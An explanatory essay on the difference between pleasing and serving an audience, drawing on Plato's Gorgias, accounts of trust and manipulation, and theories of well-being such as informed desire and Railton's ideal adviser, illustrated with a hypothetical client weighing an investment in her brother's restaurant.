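# Persuasion and the Audience's Real Interests: Being Trustworthy versus Seeming So

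## What does it mean to serve an audience rather than please it?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by speaking or writing to them. Anyone who attempts this, such as a doctor, politician, salesperson or chatbot, is called an adviser here, whether or not anyone asked for their advice. An adviser can tell people what they would like to hear or what would do them good, and often these are the same. When they differ, it is hard to say what a good adviser is, and harder for the audience to find one. Philosophers have approached this problem by analysing ideas such as manipulation and trust, and economists by modelling what advisers stand to gain. More recently, AI researchers have faced it when deciding what their systems should aim at when people ask them for help.

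### Maya and the restaurant

Maya's brother is opening a restaurant, and she asks a financial adviser whether she should put her retirement savings into it. She hopes to hear yes. She also wants a secure old age and to stay on good terms with her brother.

The adviser could try to satisfy at least four things. One is what Maya says she wants, which is probably an honest opinion about the restaurant. If he took her words literally, he could judge the menu, the location and the accounts without mentioning that these savings are all she has. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses the same problem in asking what designers should build AI systems to follow. Its example of an instruction obeyed too literally is King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold.

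Maya also rewards one answer more than the other. If the adviser says yes, she will brighten, thank him and perhaps send her friends to him. If he says no, she may go quiet and try somebody else. He can see this, though she may not notice it herself, and people can sincerely ask for candour and then punish it. What she says she wants and what she rewards are both surface desires. They conflict with each other here, and either can conflict with her good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of a person who clicks on a link without gaining anything from it and without the click reflecting her values. Gabriel lists some reasons people choose things that harm them. They may not know what the choice will lead to, they may be addicted, or they may give far too much weight to the present. Maya could easily be doing the last if she puts the pleasure of hearing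 yes this afternoon ahead of thirty years of retirement.

A third candidate is her informed desire, which is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Suppose the lease lets the landlord double the rent after two years, and her brother has not read that clause. If Maya knew this, she might want to leave her savings where they are, or to give him a smaller sum that she could afford to lose. Her informed desire seems closer to what she is after, since she never wanted the investment for its own sake. But nobody can observe an informed desire. As Gabriel points out, anyone who tries to follow one has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people show, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correction.

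Finally, there is her real interest, which is what is in fact good for her. I treat this as separate from her informed desire, at least to begin with, because of a point Gabriel takes from David Hume that someone can have full information and reason soundly about means, yet still want almost anything, including her own ruin. Some philosophers think the two are the same. Maya might learn about the lease, think it through carefully, and still want to hand over everything because she has felt guilty towards her brother since they were children. Theories of a person's good disagree about whether that would be good for her.

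To please Maya is to satisfy her surface desires, and to serve her is to advance her real interests. If the restaurant is a sound investment, advising her to invest does both. Her interests can also conflict. A flat refusal might protect her savings but strain her relationship with her brother, while investing might delight him now but damage the relationship later if the money is lost. An adviser who cared about both her savings and the relationship would probably spend some of the hour on how she could help him without risking the money she needs for old age, even though she did not ask about that.

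### Ways of influencing a decision

Writers define "persuasion" differently. Some restrict it to honest argument, while others include force and threats. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) take a middle position, using the word for any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This definition is the most convenient because it lets someone call a speech persuasive without first deciding whether it was respectable.

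Advice is a contribution to someone else's decision, offered as being for that person's good. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used this feature to distinguish advice from command. A person who commands gives no reason beyond his own will, whereas a person who gives counsel draws his reasons from the benefit to the hearer. But Hobbes added that the counsellor "pretendeth only (whatsoever he intendeth)" the hearer's good, where "pretendeth" means roughly "professes". Giving advice therefore involves professing concern for the hearer, whether or not the adviser has any.

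Accounts differ on how far advice is a kind of persuasion. According to *Philosophical Advice* (2021), the defining aim of advice is to get the hearer to accept it, which makes it very close to persuasion. *Thinking Together*, a paper on the nature of advising, describes a gentler process in which two people think through a problem as if they shared it, while the problem and the decision still belong to one of them. On that account, an adviser can help by asking questions without recommending anything. Both descriptions fit parts of Maya's meeting. When her adviser asks how she would live if the restaurant closed, he is helping her think, and when he says "don't do it" he is trying to get her to agree. In either case the decision is still hers. He would no longer be advising her if he quietly moved her savings into an account she could not touch, even if doing so protected her.

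Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other good evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the hearer examines it. Maya's adviser persuades her rationally when he shows her the rent clause and explains how it would affect the restaurant's profits.

Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless she complies, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. An adviser who said he would freeze Maya's account unless she signed would be coercing her. If he instead promised to waive his fee if she signed, he would be making an offer, which most theorists do not count as coercion.

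Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers dispute the definition, and not all influence between the two seems to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which is hardly a rational argument or manipulation. Clearer examples of manipulation would be the adviser exaggerating the restaurant's prospects, making Maya feel guilty for hesitating, or dwelling on how her family will look at her if she refuses.

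In practice, advisers often mix these. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about her body. Maya's adviser could go through the accounts honestly and then remark that her mother would have been proud.

These terms describe how an influence works, not what results from it, so we can't tell from them whether the adviser is serving Maya. Rational persuasion can have bad results when an important fact is missing. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Equally, a guilt trip might keep Maya's savings safe, though whether that would excuse it is a separate and contested question.

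### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Maya cannot check most of what her adviser tells her, so she has to rely on him, and she probably also trusts him. People rely on alarm clocks, too, but while they may be disappointed when one fails to go off, it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this contrast from the philosopher Annette Baier. Most philosophers accept some version of it, agreeing that trust is more than reliance but disagreeing about what else it requires. Roughly, a person who trusts someone counts on his competence and also on his good will or commitment. If Maya's adviser turns out to be taking a commission from her brother's landlord, he has betrayed her.

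Trust usually has a limited scope. Maya may trust the adviser with her savings but not with her family quarrels, though in this case his advice about her savings will affect the quarrels.

Trustworthiness differs from both because it belongs to the adviser, not to Maya. He is trustworthy if he deserves her trust, whether or not anyone notices. Accounts of trustworthiness vary, but nearly all include competence and some kind of willingness. Hobbes asked for much the same in a counsellor. His first condition was that the counsellor's ends and interests should not conflict with those of the person he counsels, and a later one was long experience and study of the business in hand.

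Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Maya might have good evidence for trusting a man who is cheating her, such as his licence, polite letters from former clients and sensible manner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would call her trust justified but not well-grounded, meaning that the evidence supports it but the man is not trustworthy. She might also walk out on an honest adviser because he mumbles. In both cases she cannot see trustworthiness directly, so she infers it from trust cues, which are observable signs such as confidence, warmth or a certificate on the wall.

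### Two problems

To distinguish serving an audience from pleasing it, we need a standard other than the audience's satisfaction. If satisfaction were the standard, the best adviser Maya could find would be the one who reads her face most accurately and says yes. Her real interests seem a better standard, but they are hard to apply. Philosophers disagree about what real interests consist in. Maya may also disagree with her adviser about hers, and she has some claim to the last word, since the savings and the brother are hers. Other people could also use the phrase "what you really want" to overrule her. A person can hold that advisers ought to answer to their clients' real interests without holding that advisers may decide for their clients, but it takes some argument to show why the first view doesn't lead to the second.

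Audiences choose advisers by appearances, so an adviser may gain more from seeming trustworthy than from being so. Suppose Maya consults two advisers about an investment. One has read the lease carefully and tells her, with several qualifications, that the investment is probably a mistake. The other is charming but has not read it, and he tells her that she has a wonderful eye for an opportunity. If she cannot tell which of them knows what he is talking about, she may well hire the second, who has also avoided the work of reading the lease.

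The sociologists Przepiorka and Diekmann note in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (2013) that someone deciding whom to trust benefits from knowing who deserves it, while those who might be trusted benefit from being trusted whether or not they deserve it. Honest advisers therefore have a reason to make their honesty known, and dishonest ones have a reason to appear honest.

In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts develop the philosopher Karen Jones's remark that trustworthiness is inefficient when nobody can detect it. People who would benefit from depending on a trustworthy person have to guess whom to trust, or manage alone. The trustworthy person misses out on the credit, respect and resources that come with being trusted. A careful adviser therefore has good reason to think about how he comes across, and doing so doesn't mark him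 as a fraud. It matters for Maya's sake as well as his own, because advice can't help her if she rejects it.

The two problems are closely connected. If every piece of advice came with an accurate label showing what it would do to Maya's old age and her relationship with her brother, she could compare the labels and take the better advice. Charm would help an adviser very little, and the best way to get chosen would be to give advice that served her. She would hardly need to trust anybody, since trust matters only where there is no guarantee. The problem of appearances would mostly be gone, but some trouble would remain. She might read the label and take the yes anyway, as people smoke after reading the warning on the packet. And an adviser with an excellent label today could still mishandle her money next year.

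In practice, Maya must choose between two advisers without being able to see which one is serving her real interests. She will pay the adviser this week, but the restaurant will take years to succeed or fail. Even then she will learn less from the result than she might think, because sound restaurants sometimes close and foolish ones sometimes flourish, and she will never see how her life would have gone had she chosen differently. She would face the same problem even if philosophers agreed on what her real interests are.

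Better trust cues would not be enough either, unless someone had also specified what the adviser should be trusted to do. An adviser might follow his clients' instructions promptly and never cheat them. If Maya wants someone to carry out her instructions, she can trust him completely, and he will move her retirement savings into the restaurant by Friday if she tells him to.

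## Why did Plato call rhetoric a kind of flattery?

In the *Gorgias*, a dialogue about public speaking written nearly 2,400 years ago, Plato distinguished pleasing an audience from serving it. Athenian citizens decided lawsuits and public policy by listening to speeches and then voting, and ambitious men paid teachers to show them rhetoric, the skill of speaking persuasively. In the dialogue, which Walter Lamb translated in 1925, the philosopher Socrates debates Gorgias, one of the most famous of these teachers. When Gorgias gets into difficulties, his follower Polus takes over, and then Callicles, an Athenian starting a political career. Scholars cite the text by the pages of a Renaissance edition, so 464d means section d of page 464.

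### Gorgias and the unwilling patient

Gorgias describes his art as the ability to persuade judges, councillors and assemblies, and says that anyone who has it will have the doctor as his slave (452e). Socrates gets him to agree that some persuasion produces knowledge, as when a teacher persuades his pupils about arithmetic, and some produces belief, which may be true or false. An orator in court leaves the jury with belief, because nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in so short a time (454e–455a).

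Gorgias offers two medical examples as proof of his power. He has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused to take their medicine or undergo surgery, and has persuaded them by rhetoric alone when the doctor could not (456b). He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before the Assembly for a post as physician, the orator would get it (456b–c). He presents both examples as evidence of the same skill, but the patients get the treatment a doctor chose for them, while the city would get a physician who knows no medicine.

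Dow (2024) points out in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?* that Socrates never explicitly objects to Gorgias's bedside visits. On those visits, medicine determines both what Gorgias recommends and its purpose, whereas in politics the orator pursues whatever he himself thinks best.

Socrates attacks the example of the contest for the post. The orator would beat the doctor only in front of a crowd, meaning people who know no medicine. So a man who does not know the subject is more convincing than one who does, but only to others who do not know it. He does not need to understand the subject, only to have "some device of persuasion" that makes him appear to understand it (459a–c). Gorgias is not embarrassed, and asks whether it isn't a great convenience to be a match for all the professionals after learning a single art.

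### The cook and the doctor

When Polus asks Socrates what rhetoric is, Socrates answers that it is a knack for producing pleasure, not an art, and that it is part of a wider practice he calls flattery (462b–463b). A body can seem healthy without being so, and Socrates claims the same is true of a soul (464a). Two arts look after the real health of the body, and two look after that of the soul. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, notes that one art in each pair maintains good condition and the other restores it. Each of the four arts has a form of flattery that imitates it.

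| Task | Real art | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the body fit | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
| Curing the body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Keeping the soul in order | Legislation | Sophistry (the sophists' paid teaching) |
| Curing the soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Socrates pairs rhetoric with justice because he has the courts in mind. He believes that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's own soul and that punishment cures it, so a guilty man ought to hurry to the judge as he would to a doctor (480a–b). A clever speech that gets him acquitted pleases him but leaves his soul uncured.

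Socrates uses "flattery" to cover much more than compliments, applying it to anyone who serves pleasure without caring whether the result is better or worse (501c). Some rhetoric seems hard to fit this definition. Polus tries to refute Socrates by describing a man on the rack whose torturers castrate him and burn out his eyes (473c), which nobody would call pleasant to hear. Carone, in *Socratic Rhetoric in the Gorgias* (2005), suggests that the listeners enjoy having their values confirmed, since they can agree with Polus that no one would choose such a fate. If she is right, a speaker can flatter a crowd even with a description that horrifies it.

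Socrates complains that flattery aims at the pleasant and ignores the best, and that it cannot explain what it does. The cook relies on routine and memory, whereas the doctor has studied the patient's nature and can give reasons for the treatment (465a, 501a). But a practice can have the first fault without the second. A modern food company may know exactly why sugar and fat please people, and can test its recipes on thousands of them. It would then have something like an art by Socrates' standard, but its customers would be no healthier. His case depends mostly on the complaint about aims, and on the further point that cookery pretends to know which foods are best for the body (464d). A cook who told people that his cakes were delicious and bad for them would escape much of the charge.

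Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before children, or before men as foolish as children, over which of them understands good and bad food. The doctor, he says, "would starve to death" (464d–e). Near the end of the dialogue, he says that if anyone ever puts him on trial, he will be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (521e). The cook will remind the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and gives them bitter drinks, whereas the cook has given them all sorts of nice things. The doctor can only reply that he did it for their health, and the children will howl (522a). Plato's first readers knew that an Athenian jury had sentenced the real Socrates to death in 399 BC.

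Socrates thinks the children would not learn better with time, because the harm comes late. Caterers stuff people with good food, and when illness follows years later, the sufferers blame whoever is advising them at the time and go on praising the men who fed them (518c–519a). He expects Athens to do the same when its harbours, walls and tribute money bring trouble. In the myth that closes the dialogue, judges had been making mistakes because people came to trial alive, clothed in handsome bodies, wealth and good family, with witnesses to speak for them. Zeus's remedy, which no living audience can use, is to have both judge and judged dead and naked (523c–e). Socrates draws a lesson for the person on trial, who should study to be good rather than to seem so (527b). Plato sharpens this contrast in the *Republic* with an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just.

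The image is persuasive but a little unfair. Most adults will swallow bitter medicine. Socrates says earlier that a city appointing doctors has to choose the most skilful (455b), and doctors in Athens made a living, partly because they and their patients agreed that the goal was health. Socrates and his fellow citizens don't agree on what a healthy soul is, and nobody in the dialogue produces a doctor of souls whose credentials both sides accept. The cook's victory shows how a good adviser could lose, but a quack with nasty medicine would lose to the cook too, so losing doesn't show that an adviser is good.

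### Doing what seems best and doing what one wants

Polus objects that, whatever rhetoric is, orators are powerful men who, like tyrants, can kill, rob or banish anyone they please (466b–c). Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do what seems best to them but almost nothing they want (466d–e). Polus calls this claim monstrous.

1. If someone does one thing for the sake of another, what he wants is the other thing. A patient who takes painful medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth (467c–d).
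2. Acts such as walking, sailing or putting a man to death are in themselves neither good nor bad, and people do them for the sake of something good (467e–468b).
3. So nobody wants to kill, banish or confiscate simply for its own sake. We want to do these things if they benefit us, and if they harm us we do not (468c).
4. An orator or tyrant may have a man killed because he thinks it better for himself, when it is really worse. He then does what seems best to him, but not what he wants (468d).
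5. Polus has agreed that great power is good for whoever has it. A man in this position therefore does not have great power, however many people he can kill (468e).

This is an early version of the distinction between surface desires and real ones. Socrates says that the tyrant has failed to get what he himself wants, which is a stronger claim than that he has chosen badly. As the Victorian translator Benjamin Jowett put it, bad men do what they think best "but not what they desire".

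The conclusion does not follow. The opening step is too strong, because the patient surely wants to take the medicine in some sense, or he would not lift the spoon. By the third step Socrates has a better version, on which people want such things on condition that they do some good. But a person can still want something when that condition fails. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of poison, thinking it is water. He wants water, and the glass contains none. Yet the obvious explanation for why he reaches for this glass and not the jug beside it is that he wants to drink what is in the glass. He would lose that desire if he discovered his mistake, but until then he has it. So a person who wants the good in general can also want the particular harmful thing in front of him, even though it will frustrate the want he cares about more.

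Shaw (2024), in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, describes a tension in the argument that many readers have felt. A want has to be a person's own, from his point of view, yet Socrates also requires it to aim at what is really good for him. Polus could fairly complain that Socrates has defined "want" so that tyrants fail.

However, Socrates could drop the strong claim and keep most of what he needs. The thirsty man does not get what he was after, whether or not he wanted the poison. Someone who regularly brings about the opposite of what he is after is not powerful in any sense worth envying. People also plausibly want the real thing, not its appearance. Maya, asking about her retirement savings, wants a secure old age and would not be satisfied with statements that only made it look secure.

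One of the two remaining gaps in the argument is the assumption that people always do what they think is good for themselves, which Polus readily grants. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, sets it beside similar claims in other dialogues. In the *Protagoras* Socrates says that no one willingly goes towards what he believes to be bad, and in the *Meno* he argues that no one really wants what is bad. A man who knowingly ruins himself out of spite would be a counterexample, and Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in such a man.

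The argument also leaves open what the good is. Polus brings up Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and a boy of about seven (471a–c). Archelaus does not seem to have got any facts wrong. If he thought it over calmly with full information, he might well say that he had wanted the throne and got it. To show that he too has failed, Socrates must separately defend the claim that doing wrong is the greatest of evils for the person who does it (469b). A tyrant whose murders backfire has failed by his own standards, whereas Archelaus has failed only if Socrates is right about the soul. Modern theories of a person's good differ on whether someone like him has failed.

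### Noble rhetoric

If the fault is flattery, a speaker should be able to avoid it. Socrates asks Callicles whether orators try to improve the citizens or merely gratify them like children, and Callicles replies that there are some of each (503a). Socrates accepts this for the sake of argument and says that the noble kind of rhetoric would try to make the citizens' souls as good as possible, telling them what is best whether or not they enjoyed hearing it (503a). The speaker may still please his audience, so long as its pleasure does not decide what he says. Socrates later adds that such an orator would always aim to bring justice and self-control into people's souls, and would sometimes refuse them what they crave, as doctors do with the sick (504d–505b).

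He also tells Callicles that he has never yet seen this kind of rhetoric. Callicles admits that he cannot name a living orator who practises it (503b), so he offers four dead statesmen, Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles. Socrates grants that they were better than current politicians at getting the city what it desired, but says that they did hardly anything to redirect those desires (517b–c). His evidence is that the Athenians convicted Pericles of embezzlement, ostracised Cimon, exiled Themistocles and nearly threw Miltiades into a pit (516a–e). He argues that a herdsman is bad at his job if his gentle animals learn to kick and bite in his care, and that these men had likewise made their citizens worse.

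Socrates counts the people's turning on Pericles as proof that Pericles failed them. This is a poor test, and Socrates would do badly on it himself. Jowett asks in his introduction whether Socrates should not also "have taught the citizens better than to put him to death". Yet when Socrates imagines the people turning on him, he compares himself to a good doctor. One could reply that he never had charge of the city as Pericles did, but he does claim to be one of the few Athenians, perhaps the only one, who attempts the true art of statesmanship (521d).

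Scholars disagree about that claim. Some readers, from the ancient commentator Olympiodorus onwards, have taken Socrates to be defending a reformed kind of public speaking. Dow disagrees, arguing that "true politics" is Socrates' name for his own practice of questioning people one at a time. The dialogue offers a choice between two lives, public speaking and philosophy (500c), and a reformed public speaking would add a third that Socrates never considers. Socrates refuses to address the Assembly even though his own motives are public-spirited, so he must find fault with the role itself and not only with the men who have filled it. Dow thinks that in the passage on noble rhetoric, Socrates spells out Callicles' idea to show that nobody fits it. Dow concedes that a lack of past examples does not prove noble rhetoric impossible, but he thinks Socrates treats it as if it did.

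Renaud also identifies true rhetoric with Socratic questioning, but he rejects the common view that the *Gorgias* condemns rhetoric completely. He finds seven passages that gradually reveal a better kind, and he notes that Socrates praises one politician, Aristides, for justice in office (526b). Carone goes further in rhetoric's favour, observing that Socrates himself appeals to shame and other emotions and tells vivid stories. She sees this as putting the orator's methods to better use. Renaud quotes a similar thought from Cicero, who felt when he read Plato's mockery of orators that Plato was himself the supreme orator.

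Dow seems right about the life Socrates chooses. But the description of noble rhetoric at 503a concerns the speaker's aim and does not limit the size of the audience. Someone who rejects Socrates' pessimism about crowds can still use this description to judge a campaign speech. Private questioning is not much more successful in the dialogue. Callicles soon answers only to oblige Gorgias (501c), and later he tells Socrates, "I do not quite believe you" (513c). Renaud explains this by saying that Callicles breaks the rules of discussion and is one of the incurable souls described in the closing myth, but any adviser who failed to persuade a client could blame the client in the same way.

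### What persuasion adds to knowledge

Barney remarks that readers of Plato sometimes side with his characters against him, and Gorgias deserves at least a hearing. He compares rhetoric to boxing, and says that if a trained boxer beats his father, people should blame the boxer and not his trainer (456d–457c). But he also says that he would teach justice to any pupil who lacked it, and Socrates points out a contradiction. Anyone who has learnt justice is just, Socrates argues, so no pupil of Gorgias could ever misuse rhetoric (460a–461a). This argument depends on a very demanding idea of what it is to learn justice, and Dow thinks Gorgias meant only that his pupils were decent people in the everyday sense. Gorgias does concede something with the boxing comparison, though, because if the skill can be used for any purpose, something other than the skill must make a particular use of it good.

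Gorgias's brother had the medical knowledge to treat the patient, but it was no use to the sick man until somebody persuaded him to accept treatment. Gorgias makes the same point about the walls and harbours of Athens, which the city owed to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles and not to its craftsmen (455e). Socrates' story of the cook also supports him to some extent. The doctor starves because he can't win the children over from the cook, and they would be better off if he had learnt to speak to them.

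Plato takes this up in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue probably later than the *Gorgias*. Socrates imagines rhetoric answering its critics by saying that it forces no one to learn to speak without first learning the truth, but that even someone who knows the truth cannot systematically convince others without rhetoric (260d). He accepts this reply only if rhetoric is an art, and he insists that there is no genuine art of speaking without a grasp of the truth (260e). As Carone summarises, the *Phaedrus* also requires the speaker to understand the different kinds of soul and the kind of speech that suits each. Fitting words to the listener thus becomes part of the expert's job, whereas in the *Gorgias* it was how flatterers succeeded, since "everybody is delighted with words that are designed for his special temper" (513c). Dow leaves open whether we would recognise the resulting art as rhetoric.

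Gorgias at the bedside comes fairly close to meeting these demands, if his brother supplies the truth and Gorgias understands frightened men. But the patient could not have told from the speech alone whether it was based on a doctor's knowledge. Plato also doesn't report what Gorgias said. It might have been a plain account of what would happen without the operation, or a comforting lie about the pain.

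## What makes something a real interest rather than a surface desire?

A theory of well-being explains what makes a life go well for the person living it. This is different from what is morally right, since a good deed can leave the person who does it much worse off. Subjectivists think that things are good for a person because she wants them, or would want them under the right conditions. Objectivists think that some things are good for her whether or not she would ever want them. Socrates drew on both ideas when he argued about tyrants, starting from what the tyrant himself wants and ending with a claim about the health of the soul.

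Suppose Maya's adviser tells her not to invest her retirement savings in her brother's restaurant. Whether this advice serves her depends partly on what she is like, and we can imagine three versions of her. Unaware Maya does not know about the rent clause in the lease, and would not invest if she did. Guilty Maya knows about the clause but still wants to invest because she feels guilty about an accident she caused when she was six, in which her brother broke his leg. She wishes the guilt had less of a hold on her. Devoted Maya also knows about the clause. She has thought it over calmly, would rather be poor at eighty than leave her brother to try alone, and does not wish to be different.

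### Present desires and desires about desires

The simplest subjectivist standard is present desire. Shemmer (2011) formulates it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as the view that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. All three Mayas want to invest, so by this standard the advice serves none of them.

That is hard to believe of Unaware Maya. Shemmer gives the similar case of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The standard can also fail in the other direction. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but would love it if he tried it.

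A subjectivist can fix part of this problem using only the desires Maya already has. Unaware Maya wants to invest because she expects it to bring her a comfortable old age and a grateful brother. Philosophers call a desire instrumental when we want something as a means to something else, and intrinsic when we want it for its own sake. If only intrinsic desires count, the advice does serve her. Sobel attributes a view like this to the philosopher Donald Hubin. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes that as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it.

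This does not help Guilty Maya, who has no false beliefs about the investment. Her desires conflict, and Harry Frankfurt described this sort of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug, but he also wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt was trying to explain free will and personhood, but we can apply his idea to well-being too. If a person's real interest lies with the desire she wants to act on, the advice serves Guilty Maya, who would rather not act from guilt.

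Second-order desires can rest on ignorance too. Unaware Maya is content with her wish to invest, so this standard doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear why a second-order desire should override a first-order one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a woman who feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes that she didn't. He asks why the wish should take priority, since both are just desires. We may side with the wish only because it is kinder. If a man loves his daughter tenderly but wishes he felt less for her because he was brought up to admire toughness, his second-order desire seems to be the mistaken one.

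### Informed desire

Informed desire is an older standard. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, suggested that the desirable is what someone would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi similarly asked what someone would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. His definition is quoted by crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong.

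All of these tests support telling Unaware Maya to keep her money, and all leave Devoted Maya free to invest. Guilty Maya's case is less clear. If she dwelt on how small she was at the time of the accident, her guilt might fade, and with it her wish to invest. But some guilt survives any amount of reflection, and if hers did, she would still want to invest.

Another problem with informed desire is that becoming fully informed can itself change what a person wants. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, a person who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to look it up because she would already know. Similarly, a fully informed Maya would not want a financial adviser, though the actual Maya badly needs one. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learnt mathematics and discovered the joy of proving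 theorems. That self might long to tackle a hard problem, but we learn very little from this about what would be good for the labourer.

### Railton's ideal adviser

Peter Railton avoided this difficulty by defining a person's real interests through the advice an informed version of that person would give. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he calls the actual person A and the informed version A+, and his definition has four steps.

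1. Take A as he is and remove every limit on his powers of thought and imagination. Give him all the facts about his body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, along with the laws that govern them, and make him faultless at choosing means to his ends. He is now A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, "or, more generally, to seek", if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. What A+ wants for himself does not matter.
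3. The facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to this answer give A an objective interest in whatever A+ picks out.
4. X is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

Railton restates the idea in another paper from the same year, which Shemmer quotes. He says a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

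Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better.

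Railton argues that interests are real because they help explain why Tad recovers and Lonnie does not. Interests can also shape what people later want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises this part of the theory: Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better and gradually learn to want it when he is ill. This kind of learning depends on quick results and repeated chances, and Maya will have neither.

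Under the third step of the definition, facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make clear liquids good for him, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The recommendation itself does not make them good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay, where an expert who knew all the physics would assign the correct probability to an event but would not make it correct by doing so.

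Unaware Maya's ideal adviser would recommend keeping the money. Guilty Maya's adviser would have to consider how guilt would affect her if she refused, just as Lonnie-Plus considers Lonnie's dislike of clear liquids. If refusing would torment her for the rest of her life, her adviser might prefer that she give a small sum. Devoted Maya's adviser would presumably agree with her.

Railton accepts that his theory may have unattractive results, since some people may by nature need unpleasant things to flourish. He would rather call such things immoral or philistine than deny that they are good for those people. On this view, becoming king of Macedonia may have been good for Archelaus, even though he committed murder to do it.

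### Goods that do not depend on wanting

An objectivist can disagree about Archelaus. Many objectivists list things that are good for people, such as health, knowledge, friendship and autonomy (roughly, running one's own life). Others derive the list from an account of human nature. On either view, these things benefit a person even if she is fully informed and doesn't care about them.

Objectivism is attractive partly because people can learn to want too little. A woman who was taught from childhood that she should have no money of her own might know all the facts and still not want any. Philosophers call desires that have adapted to a person's situation in this way adaptive preferences. An objectivist can say that she lacks something good for her. Some subjectivists reply by counting only the desires she would have under ideal conditions of autonomy. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without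 Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this is a mistake, and that a subjectivist can leave her attitudes as they are and still explain why her well-being should not be limited to satisfying her adaptive preferences.

Objectivism has its own difficulties. If Devoted Maya asks why security in old age is better for her than helping her brother, saying that security is on the list barely answers her. The list probably includes close family ties as well, and somebody has to decide how much each item counts. An objectivist could therefore side with Devoted Maya, although many would say she is giving up too much. Shemmer thinks philosophers from Hobbes onwards based the good on desire because repeated attempts to find an independent notion of it had failed.

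The table shows whether the advice to keep the savings out of the restaurant would serve each Maya.

| Standard | Unaware Maya | Guilty Maya | Devoted Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present desire | No, unless only intrinsic desires count | No, if the guilt is stronger | No |
| Second-order desire | No | Yes | No |
| Informed desire | Yes | Only if the facts weaken her guilt | No |
| Ideal adviser | Yes | Depends how refusing would affect her | No |
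| Objective goods | Yes, if security outweighs the rest | Same condition | Same condition |

### Why theorists idealise

In 1995, the philosopher Don Loeb identified two intuitions that lead people to theories like Railton's. One is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the other is that her uninformed wants are a poor guide to it. Defining her good by her present desires keeps the connection but doesn't correct Unaware Maya's mistake. An objective list of goods corrects it, though the items on the list may have nothing to do with her. Defining her good by what she would want if she knew more seems to satisfy both intuitions.

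The idea is appealing in small cases. Sobel mentions the parent who tells a child to try some food because the child might like it. The child doesn't want the food yet, but the parent's reason depends on the child's own tastes. The idea is harder to defend in larger cases, because a fully informed person would have to know much more than how something tastes.

### Can one person compare every life?

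Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable. As crazy88 and a co-author reconstruct the argument, nobody can evaluate certain lives without experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel later illustrated the problem with first kisses: after a few kisses, nobody can find out what another would have been like as their very first.

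One way round this is for the ideal adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive her insane. Her opinions would also change over time, so it would matter when we asked for her advice. And after such a rich existence, she might conclude that her ordinary self was so limited that she would be better off dead.

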